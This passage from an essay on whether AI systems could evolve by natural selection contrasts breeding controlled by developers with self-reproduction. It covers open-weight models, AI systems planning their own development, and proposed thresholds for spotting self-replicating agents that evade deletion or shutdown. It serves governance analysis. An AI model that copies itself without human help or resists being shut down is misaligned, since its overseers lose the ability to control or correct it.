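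Müller and colleagues and Boudry disagree less about practice than about theory. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Boudry thinks this principle ignores the harm done by rejecting useful technology, and cites the children who went blind from vitamin A deficiency while bans kept Golden Rice from them. But he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

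### Who controls the copying now

Whether present AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions depends partly on what counts as an individual. Running copies of one model have the same weights, so they have no differences to pass on, and selection can't favour one over another. Different models do differ, and developers build new ones with the methods, data and code of earlier ones. Agents can also differ in their instructions, tools and stored memories, all of which people can copy.

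| Population | What varies | What successors inherit | What decides which variants multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | Instructions | Nearly all of the parent's instructions | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Programs in Avida | Instructions | Nearly all of the parent's instructions | The same competition, plus researchers' rewards |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed model | Most of the parent's code | Researchers' tests |
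| Companies' closed models | Design, data and training | Methods, data and some code | Developers and customers |
| Open-weight models | Weights, after further training or merging | Most of the original weights | Anyone who downloads them |

All five populations meet the three conditions to some degree, but only Tierra's programs and, in part, Avida's multiply without anyone choosing them. People chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, so Boudry's description of it as breeding is more accurate than Müller and colleagues' view that it was gradually moving towards an ecosystem.

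Closed models are also more like livestock than wildlife, because even a widely used model has no successor unless its developer builds one. This limits the speed of selection. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, but if a company releases a new generation every six months, a design with a 10% advantage needs nearly 25 years to grow from 1% of the population to a majority. A good design can spread much faster through imitation or when a company switches to it, but in both cases people make the change because they expect it to help them.

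Developers have less control over open-weight models. Once others have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or prevent them from changing it. People still do the selecting, but nobody can set a standard for all of them. This is the present situation most like the one Müller and colleagues fear, although it would become an ecosystem in their sense only if the models began to multiply without people.

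AI systems might also take over the breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that highly intelligent systems would plan their own development, and doubt that they would submit to anything as clumsy as blind evolution. A single system might avoid it, but good planning alone would not be enough for several competing systems, because selection would still act among their designs, as it does among those of competing firms.

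People and AI might also come to reproduce as a unit. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that growing dependence between the two might lead to this, much as separate cells once combined to form larger organisms. Selection would then act on the partnership as a whole. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, says the main requirement is that children inherit whatever in the partnership affected their parents' reproductive success. Parents could meet this requirement by copying the algorithms in their own AI devices to their children's. But millions of unrelated people use the same few models, and few children inherit an assistant that has adapted to their family, so these partnerships are hardly units of selection yet.

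If the danger begins when AI systems start to reproduce by themselves, regulators need a way to recognise that point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that existing rules concentrate on what a model can do and could miss its transformation into a population. They propose checking an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

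- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has some means of producing variants, such as rewriting its code or merging with another model.
- Rewards, market success or the ability to avoid deletion affect which variants continue.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser, rented computers or a robot.

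Many useful agents already have several of these properties. Rana and Singh mention an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. If each new copy started with the revised memory, the changes would be heritable. They therefore want developers of important agents to keep records of descent, as breeders do. They would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require tests of whether people can still shut them down.

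The proposal makes the distinction between breeding and running wild much easier to apply, but it doesn't yet include a limit for each property. One measure could be the average number of working copies that each copy makes, without human help, before people remove it. As with banned minds under a singleton, the population grows only if this number is above one. Developers could estimate it in a closed test environment for systems they control. For an open-weight model, it would depend on how other people had modified the model and what access they had given it, and those people wouldn't have to keep records or tell anyone.
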